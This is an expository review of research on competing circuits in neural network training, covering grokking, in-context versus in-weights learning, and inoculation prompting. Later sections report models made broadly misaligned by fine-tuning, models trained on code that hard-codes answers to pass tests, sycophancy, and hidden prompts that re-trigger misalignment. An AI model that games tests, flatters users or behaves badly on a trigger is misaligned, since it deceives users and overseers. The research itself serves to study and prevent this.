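Efficiency explains why a generalising circuit might eventually win but not why it takes so long to form. Varma and colleagues leave that question open. One proposed answer is that grokking is a transition from "lazy" to "rich" learning. The network first fits the data with the features it already has, as in the neural tangent kernel regime described earlier, and later learns new ones. According to Singh and colleagues, Tanishq Kumar and his co-authors connected grokking to this transition in a study of polynomial regression.

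On this view, a network can fit its training set before it has learned the features it needs for new examples, so the delay requires neither weight decay nor a separate memorising circuit. But the view does not by itself explain ungrokking, in which a network that already has the right features stops using them after losing some of its training data. Both accounts could be right, with slow feature learning causing the delay and efficiency determining which solution lasts.

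Varma and colleagues consider other explanations of grokking. Some researchers attribute it to "slingshots", sudden spikes in the loss, but most of the runs in the efficiency experiments had no such spikes. The *Omnigrok* account fits the theory more easily, since large starting weights could cause the difference in how fast the two circuits are learned, though Varma and colleagues think something else causes it in arithmetic tasks.

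Two studies from 2026 measured how the delay depends on weight decay. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks with two hidden layers on modular addition and division in 384 configurations. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 generalised. Across those runs, the time to generalise roughly followed

T ∝ H^(−0.27) · D^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64)

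Here H is the network's width, D the fraction of possible examples in the training set, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the data made generalisation about four times as fast, and doubling the weight decay about 1.6 times as fast. The formula explained 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time.

Verma found a similar pattern in transformers. As weight decay rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the time to grok fell from 1,090 epochs to 83, so a twentyfold increase made grokking about 13 times as fast. Both studies used AdamW, in which weight decay shrinks every weight at each step by a fraction ηλ, the learning rate times the weight decay. If the delay were only the time unused memorising weights take to fade, doubling the weight decay would halve it. The observed effect is weaker, which suggests that the delay also includes time for the generalising circuit to form.

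Both researchers also looked for the minimum weight decay needed for grokking. Verma estimated a threshold of 0.0158 for one type of transformer, with almost no grokking below it. Kataria conjectured a threshold of about 1.0, below which memorising remains stable. If networks below these thresholds never generalised, that would contradict the claim that weight decay affects only the speed of generalisation. But both studies stopped training after a fixed time. By Kataria's formula, a network that generalised after 40,000 steps at a weight decay of 1.0 would need about 175,000 at 0.1, more than the limit of 150,000. Some of Kataria's networks, though fewer than 60%, still generalised at 0.1. In a second set of Verma's experiments, 7 of 40 networks generalised at 0.003, well below the 0.0158 threshold.

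With very strong weight decay (a value of 10), all the attention heads in Verma's networks developed identical patterns and the networks did not grok. So the prediction that weight decay does not change the outcome can hold only when the decay is weak enough for useful circuits to survive.

Kataria also measured parameter norms in 14 runs with a clear delay. In every run, the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation, and the median ratio was 0.42. We would expect this if the generalising solution were more efficient, but Kataria did not compare the logits at the two points, so the ratio does not measure efficiency directly.

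The evidence therefore supports efficiency mainly as an explanation of which circuit training keeps when weight decay is present and the network can learn both circuits. It predicts the direction of the change when the dataset shrinks, and it correctly predicts that moderate changes in weight decay will not alter the result. It does not predict which circuits a network will find or how quickly, and it cannot account for the later collapses. Efficiency is also harder to apply outside simple tasks. Varma and colleagues point out that a language model needs many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, and none of them fits all the training data alone. Their norms therefore cannot be compared on a common set of logits.

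## Can rival circuits also help each other?

The circles in modular addition cooperated, since several together picked out the right answer more clearly than any one could alone. Rivals can also help each other form. The efficiency theory assumes that competing circuits have separate weights, but if two circuits share weights, training that strengthens one can also build part of the other. The most detailed evidence that rivals help each other form comes from *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025). "Coopetition" is a game theory term for competing and cooperating at the same time.

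The paper concerns in-context learning, a network's ability to work out a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights. In-weights learning is the ordinary kind, in which training stores the information in the weights. Two years earlier, in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) had found that in-context learning can disappear after it emerges. They trained most of their networks for 50 million steps, whereas an earlier study with the same set-up had stopped at 500,000. In-context learning peaked and then faded, although the training loss kept falling. This also happened in deeper networks, and increasing the number of classes only slowed the decline. They described this as the opposite of grokking, because the more general strategy came first and then faded.

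### A task that two strategies can solve

In their 2025 study, Singh and colleagues reproduced the effect in a network small enough to analyze in detail, an attention-only transformer with two layers of eight heads each. The data were images of handwritten characters, rotated and flipped to produce 12,800 classes of 20 drawings each. Each input contained two labelled drawings followed by an unlabelled one, the query, and the network had to give the query's label.

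One of the two labelled drawings always showed the same character as the query, so the network could find the match and copy its label. But each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels instead. To find out which strategy it was using, the researchers built four tests. In the examples below, characters P, Q and R have the labels 24, 25 and 26 in training, and the query is always a drawing of P:

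| Sequence | Labelled drawings | In-context learning | In-weights learning | Hybrid strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | P = 24, Q = 25 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| In-context test | P = 0, Q = 1 | 0 | No help | No help |
| In-weights test | Q = 25, R = 26 | No help | 24 | No help |
| Hybrid test | Q = 24, R = 26 | No help | 24 | 24 |
| Flip test | P = 25, Q = 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |

The hybrid, which the paper calls context-constrained in-weights learning, uses memorised labels but chooses only among labels that appear in the input. The researchers had not expected it, but inferred it because the network came to do well on the hybrid test while almost never getting the in-weights test right. Even after a run 16 times as long as the main one, accuracy on that test was only 0.08%, compared with 0.008% for guessing.

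The Flip test shows which strategy dominates, because the two strategies give opposite answers on it. A score of 1 means the network follows the labels in the input, and a score of 0 means it follows the labels from training. In-context learning formed first and raised the score. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present and the score fell. By the end, the score was 0 and the network's accuracy on the hybrid test was close to 100%. Different random starting weights changed the timing but not the overall pattern.

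### One second layer for both strategies

In-context learning relied on induction heads in the second layer, which used information from the first. Suppose the input is P = 24, Q = 25, followed by another drawing of P as the query. First-layer heads at the label 24 attend to the previous position and store the information that a P came before. Second-layer heads at the query then attend to the label that followed a P, which is 24, and copy it to the output.

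When the network switched to the hybrid, the second-layer heads still matched the query against a record at each label and copied the label that fitted. But at each label's position, the first-layer heads now attended mainly to the label itself instead of the drawing before it. Singh and colleagues believe that the record at 24 then describes a typical P, as learned in training, though they could not verify this directly. This would explain the Flip test. With P = 25 and Q = 24, the old first layer records P at 25, whereas the new one would record it at 24.

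They tested this account by splicing together layers from copies of the network saved at different times. They first combined the second layer from the end of training with the first layer from each earlier copy. Except in the initial period, when the network had learned little, each spliced network behaved much like the copy that supplied its first layer. The final second layer could therefore still perform in-context learning when paired with an earlier first layer. In the reverse experiment, they fixed the first layer at one moment and used later versions of the second, and the network continued to behave as it had at that moment. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that the switch took place in the first layer.

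A one-layer network also learned the hybrid, but in the two-layer network the hybrid came to depend on both layers. Removing the first layer's contribution to the records that second-layer heads match against reduced accuracy on the hybrid test from 98.7% to 57.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels.

### How the eventual winner helps the early leader

If the hybrid is the better strategy in the long run, it is not obvious why in-context learning appears at all. Singh and colleagues argue that the hybrid helps build the second layer that in-context learning needs. They first trained a new network on sequences whose labels changed at random from one input to the next, so that only in-context learning could work. The network made little progress. When they gave it the second layer from the end of the main run and kept those weights fixed, it learned quickly.

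That second layer came from a network that had once used in-context learning, and this history might have made it suitable. To rule this out, the researchers trained another network on data that only the hybrid could solve, and transplanted its second layer at various stages of training. Only layers taken between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences allowed in-context learning to form. So training on the hybrid alone can produce a second layer that in-context learning can use, but only for a time, probably because the layer later becomes too specialised.

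The same hybrid-only network also provided evidence of competition. When the researchers switched it to the ordinary data early enough, in-context learning appeared for a while and then faded as usual. When they switched it after the hybrid had fully formed, in-context learning never appeared. This is consistent with gradient starvation, since by then the hybrid already answered the training sequences correctly.

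The hybrid seems to help and harm in-context learning much more than in-context learning helps or harms the hybrid. In another experiment, the researchers prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous position, which blocked in-context learning throughout training. The hybrid still developed at roughly its usual pace, so in-context learning was neither necessary for it nor much of an obstacle to it.

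Chance features of the starting weights do not explain the early lead either. The researchers identified three first-layer heads that in-context learning had relied on, then retrained the network from the same starting weights with those heads switched off. In-context learning still formed, slightly later and using other heads.

### A mathematical model of coopetition

Singh and colleagues condensed their account into a model with four vectors, or lists of numbers. Vectors **a** and **d** stand for the first-layer parts specific to in-context learning and the hybrid, and **b** and **c** stand for the parts they share. Each vector has a target, marked with a star. The errors of the two strategies are

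M₁ = ‖**a***⊗**b***⊗**c*** − **a**⊗**b**⊗**c**‖²

M₂ = ‖**d***⊗**b***⊗**c*** − **d**⊗**b**⊗**c**‖²

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squares of the results. Because the vectors multiply one another, a strategy works only when all three of its parts are in place. The full loss is

L = (M₁ + μ₁) · M₂ + α‖**a**⊗**d**‖²

Because the errors are multiplied, progress by either strategy lowers the loss. The constant μ₁ gives the hybrid its long-run advantage, because even if in-context learning is perfect (M₁ = 0), a loss of μ₁ · M₂ remains that only the hybrid can remove. The last term penalises the network for having both **a** and **d**, as when the same first-layer heads would have to attend to two different places.

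Differentiating the loss shows how the strategies affect each other. The slopes for **a**, **d** and the shared vector **b** are

∂L/∂**a** = M₂ · ∂M₁/∂**a** + 2α‖**d**‖² · **a**

∂L/∂**d** = (M₁ + μ₁) · ∂M₂/∂**d** + 2α‖**a**‖² · **d**

∂L/∂**b** = M₂ · ∂M₁/∂**b** + (M₁ + μ₁) · ∂M₂/∂**b**

Both strategies contribute to the slope for **b**, so each can help train **b** for the other. The slopes for **a** and **d** show the competition. As in-context learning improves, M₁ falls and **d** receives less signal, but the signal never disappears because μ₁ remains. If **d** eventually brings M₂ close to zero, **a** loses its signal and the penalty shrinks it toward zero.

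In the simulations, **d** had 160 entries and the other vectors had 20, which made the hybrid slower to learn. With μ₁ and α both at 0.1, in-context learning formed first and then vanished, as in the transformer. The hybrid also became slightly worse for a short time as in-context learning formed. The researchers had not designed the model to show this, but when they looked again at the transformer's loss curves, they found a similar dip in performance. With μ₁ at zero, in-context learning formed first and stayed.

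The model shows that these ingredients are enough to produce the observed pattern. It does not explain why the hybrid has a long-run advantage or why the first-layer parts conflict, because the researchers wrote both into the loss.

The researchers did propose a reason for the hybrid's advantage. In-context learning has to match the query with a different drawing of the same character, whereas the hybrid matches it with a label that never varies. They predicted that in-context learning should no longer be at a disadvantage if the two drawings were identical. When they changed the training data in this way, in-context learning persisted, with the Flip score settling at 1. A 12-layer network trained on similarly altered data showed no sign of losing it either, but that result is weaker evidence because in-context learning had not completely faded in the comparison run when training stopped.

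### Competition without shared parts

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) explains a similar rise and fall using two circuits that share nothing. The paper's transformer has one attention layer followed by a block of ordinary neurons. It sees 100 labelled items, then a copy of one of them, and must give the copy's label. In a simplified version of the model, the neurons memorise labels, the attention layer copies them from the input, and the model adds the two logits.

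Two numbers describe the attention layer. β measures how strongly the query attends to the matching item, and w measures how much the copied label counts towards the output. Early in training they grow according to

dw/dt = (c₁/N) · (e^β − c₂ · w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) · w · e^β

Here N is the number of labelled items in the input, and c₂ is a quantity between 0 and 1. The important factor is c₁, the average probability that the memorising neurons alone give to the wrong label. As these neurons memorise, c₁ falls and the changes described by both equations slow down. This is gradient starvation between circuits that share no weights. In-context learning never forms if memorisation finishes first.

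In separate experiments, the time the neurons needed to memorise K items grew roughly as K^0.7. The theory therefore predicts that the number of items above which in-context learning wins grows as N^1.43, close to the exponent of 1.41 measured in the full transformer. The neurons could memorise even the largest dataset in the separate experiments, so a lack of capacity does not explain in-context learning's advantage.

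The later fading requires a penalty on w. Once in-context learning has formed, the loss is approximately

c₃ · e^(−w) + (λ/2) · w²

where λ is the strength of the penalty and c₃ falls as the neurons memorise more. The loss is lowest when c₃ · e^(−w) = λ · w. With λ = 0.001, w is about 5.2 when c₃ is 1, about 1.7 when c₃ is 0.01, and only 0.09 when c₃ is 0.0001. In-context learning slows memorisation by the factor e^(−w) but does not stop it, and memorisation gradually removes the signal that had been holding w up against the penalty.

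Nguyen and Reddy made in-context learning fade by penalising the attention layer more heavily than the memorising neurons. In the 2023 paper by Singh and colleagues, stronger regularisation of the whole network made in-context learning last longer. These results seem to conflict, but a penalty on every weight also holds back memorisation, so its overall effect is harder to predict.

The disagreement over shared parts may come largely from the choice of network. Nguyen and Reddy's network has neurons that can memorise without attention. The two-layer network in the coopetition study has no such neurons, so both strategies must use attention heads. When Singh and colleagues added blocks of neurons to it, they found similar results in the main setting, but in another setting in-context learning faded and then returned.

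In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) also treat in-context and in-weights learning as separate strategies, with a gate that chooses between a predictor for each. They derive conditions under which each strategy emerges and report that a full transformer behaves similarly.

### The same strategies, shared differently

Two other studies use sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The network sees a sequence from one of a fixed set of chains and predicts the next state. It can estimate the probabilities from the sequence, or recognise which training chain produced the sequence and recall that chain's probabilities. The first approach also works for new chains. Either approach can use the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs, which makes four strategies.

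*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) found that a weighted average of these four strategies matched a trained network's predictions almost perfectly. With 64 training chains, most of the weight went first to estimation from single states, then to estimation from pairs, and later moved slowly to recall based on pairs, which predicts the training chains better. The average describes the network's changing behaviour well, but the shifts in weight are weak evidence of competition during training. The four weights must add up to one, so one can rise only if another falls, even if the circuits don't compete.

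Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, aim to unify findings like these from different experimental settings. They propose that a network's preference for a strategy depends on how well the strategy explains the data and how complex it is. Their framework predicts that the time before memorisation takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

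*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* examines a network trained on Markov chains and finds that the two pair-based strategies both use first-layer attention to the previous state but differ in the second layer, the reverse of what Singh and colleagues found. For estimation, second-layer heads find earlier occurrences of the current state and read off what followed. For recall, they average over the whole sequence to summarize the chain, and later neurons use this summary to look up the chain's probabilities.

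The paper also tests competition by slowing one circuit. It reduces the rate at which the network learns to attend to the previous state, without changing what the network can compute. The estimating circuit normally formed when there were more than about 94 training chains, but after this change it needed roughly twice as many. The result is clear because the rival at that stage was recall based on single states, which does not use attention to the previous state. The same intervention would probably have slowed both competitors if the rival had been recall based on pairs.

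Components that start out doing the same job can also come to cooperate. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained a network with three attention heads on sequences in which the next item depended on three groups of earlier positions, some more important than others. By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group. When a head switched groups, the others made up for its lost contribution.

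Yüksel and colleagues call the early stage competitive because the heads learn the same pattern. The two-weight example suggests that this overlap would make each head slow the others, but the overlap alone does not prove that it did. In a simplified version of the network, heads that started out identical never separated, and the network learned only the first pattern. Small initial differences therefore gave one head a lead and also allowed the heads to learn different patterns.

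### Counting the competitors

Which circuits compete in the network of Singh and colleagues depends on where we draw their boundaries. If a circuit runs from input to logits, as Varma and colleagues define it, there are two, and they share most of the second layer. If we count only the parts that conflict, the competitors are two attention patterns in the first layer. Strengthening the second layer can help both strategies, so saying that they compete is accurate for the first layer but misleading for the strategies as a whole.

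The choice also affects what it means for a circuit to lose. In-context learning disappeared from the network's behaviour, but the hybrid still used much of its machinery, and restoring an old first layer was enough to bring it back. In Doshi and colleagues' corrupted-label experiment, by contrast, the two mechanisms occupied largely separate neurons.

Shared weights complicate the efficiency theory too. If two circuits use the same second layer, adding up their separate weight-decay penalties counts that layer twice. Once one circuit exists, the other adds only the penalty on the extra weights it needs, so a circuit that looks inefficient by itself may add little to the total penalty.

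One set of components can support more than one strategy, so dividing a network by its components does not settle what counts as a separate circuit. In a simplified model of the Markov-chain network, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* shows that the averaging circuit normally used for recall can also estimate the probabilities of new chains. It does so when there are enough training chains and the summary is large enough to hold all the probabilities. Someone counting circuits by their components would find one there, but someone counting by behaviour would find a memorising circuit in some networks and a generalising circuit in others.

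## Is there evidence of circuit competition in large language models?

Most of the direct evidence for competition during training comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks such as modular addition. In those networks, researchers can identify a circuit, speed up or slow down its development, and see how another circuit changes. Large language models learn many skills at once, and researchers can rarely tell which weights carry out which skill, so most studies of these models measure behaviour. Competition between circuits would explain some of that behaviour, but other mechanisms might too.

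### Why bad medical advice makes a model broadly misaligned

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. When the dataset contains harmful answers from one domain, the model often behaves badly in unrelated domains too, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The fine-tuned model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. A model that misbehaved only on medical questions should also have fitted the data, so the team asked why training had not produced one.

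Training a model to give bad medical advice without becoming generally misaligned proved difficult. Mixing in good advice from other domains did not prevent general misalignment even when only a sixth of the data was bad. The misalignment vanished at a dilution of 1 to 12, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. A penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, worked by keeping the model's answers to non-medical questions close to those of the original model. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

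Turner and colleagues then compared narrow and general solutions of three kinds. One was a single vector added to the activity of layer 24 of the model's 48 layers. The other two were LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. The comparison had three parts:

- **Efficiency.** They multiplied the fine-tuned weights by different factors and recorded the training loss at each resulting norm. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, usually at a smaller norm.
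- **Robustness to noise.** They replaced weights x with √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y, where y is random noise at right angles to x. At any given noise level ε, the narrow solution's loss rose more.
- **Stability in further training.** They removed the KL penalty from narrow models and went on training. The models became generally misaligned.

This resembles the efficiency theory of grokking, but "efficiency" here means the loss reached at a given norm, whereas Varma and colleagues compare norms at equal logits. The difference matters because the general solution also fitted the training data better, so gradient descent would favour it even without any preference for small weights.

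One of their side results resembles the critical dataset size. Repeated training produced a narrow model from about four examples with the smallest adapter, and from 15 to 25 with a larger one. Perhaps a special-purpose solution is more efficient when there is so little to fit. The parallel is loose, however, because these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

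In the comments on the post, one of the researchers suggested why the general solution might fit better. A narrow model needs something like a gate that detects medical questions, and even occasional failures of the gate add a lot to the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.51. A narrow model might give it 0.8 on 90% of questions and 0.01 on the 10% where the gate fails. The narrow model's average probability is higher (0.72), but its loss is also higher (0.66). A commenter objected that models are good at recognising medical questions and that a gate could err on the side of opening. Another commenter thought that a change of personality was easier to learn than a conditional rule.

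None of this establishes competition, because Turner and colleagues compared solutions from separate training runs. If the narrow solution is the general one plus a gate, the two would also share most of their parts. Some evidence suggests the narrow solution has this structure. With a weaker KL penalty, models showed no general misalignment until the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights, so training had produced it and then suppressed it.

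A better test would block the general direction inside the model during fine-tuning, without rewarding good answers elsewhere, and measure how quickly the narrow behaviour grows. Faster growth would suggest that competition from the general solution had been slowing it, while slower growth would suggest that the narrow solution depends on the general one. Results with the KL penalty cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the penalty directly rewards the model for being narrow.

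### Inoculation prompting

A second group of experiments bears on gradient signal. In inoculation prompting, researchers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the trait they do not want the model to learn, and leave it out when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths answers written in capitalised Spanish. Some of the training runs included a prompt that asked for Spanish or for capitals. On new questions, with a prompt that only asked for concise answers, the models showed one trait without the other at these rates:

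| Trait requested during training | Capitalised English | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 0% |
| Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Capitals | 0% | 96% |

The model trained without either request mostly showed both traits together. The effect also depended on the test prompt. When the prompt said only that the model was a helpful assistant, the model inoculated against Spanish answered in capitalised English 35% of the time.

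The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets and found large reductions in each. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that the strongest prompt reduced the share of misaligned answers from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) reported tests in four settings in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, released in the same month as Tan and colleagues' paper. In one setting, they trained a model on programming answers that hard-coded the expected result to pass the visible test. When the training prompt asked for this cheating, the model later cheated less and wrote more correct programs than a model trained without the prompt. With two of the four prompts, the model did better than before fine-tuning,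 although every training example was a cheat. The researchers think it still learned to follow instructions and write valid code.

### Less error left to correct

Both teams give much the same explanation. Training changes a model where its answers differ from the data. If the prompt already makes the model answer in Spanish, its answers are already close to the Spanish training data, so training does little to make it speak Spanish in general.

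Wichers and colleagues put this into an equation. Let T be the strength of a trait, T* its strength in the training data, and T_prompt its strength when the untrained model receives the inoculation prompt. After training with that prompt, the trait's strength without the prompt changes by

ΔT = k · (T* − T_prompt)

The factor k is the share of the change in answers with the prompt that carries over to answers without it. Suppose a trait scores 80 out of 100 in the training data and 10 in the model's normal answers, and k is 1. Ordinary training would raise the trait to 80. If a prompt already brings it to 70, training raises the score without the prompt by only 10, to 20. If the prompt brings it to 85, training lowers the score without the prompt by 5, to 5. A member of the project endorsed a similar account in a comment on the online post *Inoculation prompting*. The original idea was that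 the prompt keeps the model obedient by making the instructions match the behaviour that training reinforces.

This closely resembles gradient starvation. In a choice between two answers, a prompt that raises the probability of the trained behaviour from 1% to 90% would cut the training signal from 0.99 to 0.10, just as a rival circuit with a large margin would. In gradient starvation, however, the behaviour comes from a circuit that grew during the same training, whereas here an instruction activates abilities the model already had.

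Several results support this explanation. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally protected better against it. The correlations were 0.57 for cheating in one model, 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for toxicity and 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt worded much like a successful one, but which did not mention the flaw in the training data, gave no protection against emergent misalignment. They also taught a model that a character called Alice speaks German. The prompt "You are Alice" then inoculated that model against speaking German, but not a model that had not learned the association.

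The protection can be very specific. In the sycophancy experiment, the training examples showed the model praising users and agreeing with their answers. Training with prompts that asked for praise reduced later praise, but the model still agreed with wrong answers. Starvation would predict this, since a prompt for praise does not reduce the error on agreement. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's mistake. Starvation would help explain this too, since removing the training signal for agreement does not create one for correction.

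Other results fit less well. In Wichers and colleagues' main programming experiment, none of the prompts made the untrained model cheat, yet they still protected it from learning to cheat during training. Tan and colleagues studied a model that became fond of owls when trained on lists of numbers written by an owl-loving model. A prompt about hating owls prevented this, but one about loving birds did not. They suspect the model had learned to give the word "owl" more prominence, in which case the prompt had to contain the word but did not have to express affection.

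### Learning the trait only for one prompt

The main rival explanation is that the model does learn the unwanted trait but ties it to the training prompt, so the trait stays hidden when the prompt is removed. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) tested this in seven settings with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about the planet Venus. If only the remaining error mattered, these prompts should have had no effect. They suppressed some traits in most of the settings, but not in the experiment with capitalised Spanish.

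In the same work, a fixed inoculation prompt often suppressed the desired trait as well. A prompt that asks for capitals doesn't make a model speak French, so it should leave the error on French unchanged, but the model didn't speak French on ordinary prompts after training. When the researchers used thousands of rewordings instead of one fixed prompt, the model spoke French on ordinary prompts and still didn't write in capitals. In most other settings, rewording also brought back some of the unwanted trait. The researchers still conclude that inoculation, when it works well, is mainly a real effect on the targeted trait, though each data point came from a single training run.

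Hidden traits can be easy to bring back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models whose fine-tuning would normally lead them to identify as Hitler. When trained with one inoculation prompt, they never did so by default, but they did 90% of the time when the prompt was used again. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the training prompts contained an invented word for a quarantined environment. The model's misalignment score was 0.21 by default and 0.51 when a test prompt mentioned quarantine. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts that revived the behaviour more strongly also produced internal activity closer to that of the inoculation prompt. The study measured internal activity as well as behaviour, but it did not identify a circuit.

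The two explanations predict different values of k. If the model ties everything it learns to the prompt, k should be near zero. Wichers and colleagues measured k for eight traits in GPT-4.1 mini, under four combinations of data and prompt, and it was consistently close to 1. Much less carried over in the French experiment, which used a similar design and a Qwen model. Tests that restore the prompt also give mixed evidence. The Hitler result favours conditional learning, but *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that some protection remained with the prompt present.

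Both mechanisms may operate together. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* proposes that the model quickly learns to show the trait in response to the prompt, which removes the need to learn a general version. This would explain why prompts that at first drew out no cheating could still protect against it. It would also be a clearer case of circuit competition, because a conditional circuit would have grown first and reduced the training pressure for a general one to develop.

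Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by saving copies of the model throughout fine-tuning and measuring the gradient signal for the trait under the training prompt. If the prompt itself causes starvation, the signal should be weak from the first step. If learning is purely conditional, the signal should be strong but mostly change the model's response to that prompt. If starvation and conditional learning both occur, the signal should start strong and fade as the conditional response forms, before the general trait has grown.

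### Supplying the trait from inside the network

Researchers can also induce the unwanted trait without a prompt. Chen and colleagues introduced one such method, preventative steering, in their 2025 work on persona vectors. During fine-tuning, researchers add a fixed vector to the model's activations to push it towards the trait, then remove the vector when training ends. Wichers and colleagues' equation also applies here, because it covers anything that changes how strongly the model shows the trait during training.

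Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) came closer to an experiment on two circuits in *Inoculation Adapters*. They trained one adapter on the unwanted trait alone, froze it, and attached it while training a second adapter on data with both wanted and unwanted traits. They then discarded the first adapter. The two adapters have separate weights but contribute to the same output, like the weights in the two-weight example, and the experimenters control the strength of one. The loss started lower with the frozen adapter attached, as expected if that adapter leaves less error for the second to correct.

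The most useful test involved a cipher the model did not know. The training answers were in French and encoded with this cipher, which shifted each letter by an amount that depended on its position in the word. The model was meant to learn to answer in French without learning the cipher. A prompt could not make the model use a cipher it didn't know, and inoculation prompting failed to prevent the model from learning it. The frozen adapter could supply the cipher, and the second adapter learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher.

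Across nine settings, the basic version of the method suppressed unwanted traits strongly but retained less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. The uncertainty was too large to say how much better the adapters were overall, but they left fewer and weaker hidden triggers than inoculation prompts did.

These results fit starvation well, but the second adapter might also have learned behaviour that works only when the first is attached. A frozen adapter for an unrelated trait would provide a control. Varying the strength of the first adapter would also test the theory, because the signal reaching the second should fall as the first supplies more of the answer. Even then, the experiment would show only that a ready-made mechanism can starve a new one, not how often circuits do this to each other when they develop together.

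### Memorisation and generalisation during pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Grokking is harder to recognise there than in modular addition, because the model learns different parts of its data at different times, with no single point at which it has memorised everything. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) therefore looks for "local" grokking, in which generalisation lags behind memorisation for particular parts of the data, and claims to be the first to verify it. The paper also tracks changes in the model's internal states after the loss has levelled off, and proposes using them to monitor generalisation without a separate test.

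*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) studies grammar using BLiMP, a test made of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. The paper compares copies of a model saved during pretraining to find when the model begins to generalise, and examines how its internal representations change at that point.

This kind of delay could occur without a rival circuit, because the features that grammar depends on may take a long time to form, as in the "lazy to rich" account of grokking. If memorisation were holding grammar back, making memorisation harder should make grammar improve sooner. Researchers could test this by penalising the weights that store particular passages and, as a control, applying an equal penalty to other weights.

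Some studies identify named circuits in language models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) finds induction heads and heads that attend to the previous word, using a signal from each head's activity during training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads in 12 language models with function-vector heads, which carry a compact summary of the task illustrated by a prompt's examples. The two kinds of head are distinct but correlated. Both may contribute to in-context learning, so they are plausible competitors, but one kind could equally help the other to form.

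We found no study that follows two rival circuits through the pretraining of a large language model and tests whether one holds back the other. Researchers could test this by adapting an experiment from the small transformers in which two strategies shared a second layer. They would resume pretraining from a copy of the model saved before induction heads appear, prevent the relevant heads from attending to the previous word, and measure the growth of function-vector heads. If induction heads and function-vector heads compete, the function-vector heads should form earlier or become stronger than in a control run in which unrelated heads are restricted. They should form later or not at all if they develop out of induction heads.

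## Is this selection, or the minimisation of one loss?

Circuits can slow one another's growth, and some survive while others vanish. In this they look rather like organisms under natural selection, and several of the papers discussed so far use terms from evolution. Gradient descent on a single loss can produce the same events without ancestors or offspring. The two descriptions require different conditions, so we can check how far each one fits.

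### Suppression is mutual

If one loss drives all the changes, two circuits must affect each other's growth equally. To see why, let a and b be the strengths of two circuits, each controlled by a single weight, and let L(a, b) be the loss. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the strengths change at the rates

da/dt = −∂L/∂a

db/dt = −∂L/∂b

Differentiating b's growth rate with respect to a gives the effect of a on the growth of b, and the reverse effect follows in the same way:

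∂(db/dt)/∂a = −∂²L/∂a∂b

∂(da/dt)/∂b = −∂²L/∂b∂a

The order of differentiation makes no difference for any loss with continuous second derivatives, so the two effects are equal. If strengthening a slows or speeds up b, then strengthening b does the same to a, by the same amount. For circuits with many weights, this holds for every pair of weights.

In the two-weight example, the mixed derivative is σ(m) · σ(−m), which is 0.25 at the start. Raising either weight by 0.1 therefore lowers the other's growth rate from 0.5 to about 0.475. The effects on final strengths are also symmetric. With weight decay at 0.1, a small constant push of 0.01 on either weight raises its final value by about 0.067 and lowers the other's by about 0.033.

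This rules out a predator–prey relation between circuits. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, an extra predator changes the growth of the prey population by −βx, while an extra prey animal changes the growth of the predator population by +δy. Under gradient flow, both effects would come from the same mixed derivative of the loss, so they could not have opposite signs. The network also cannot repeat the endless cycles of those equations, because gradient flow lowers the loss whenever the weights are changing and so never returns the network to a state it has left.

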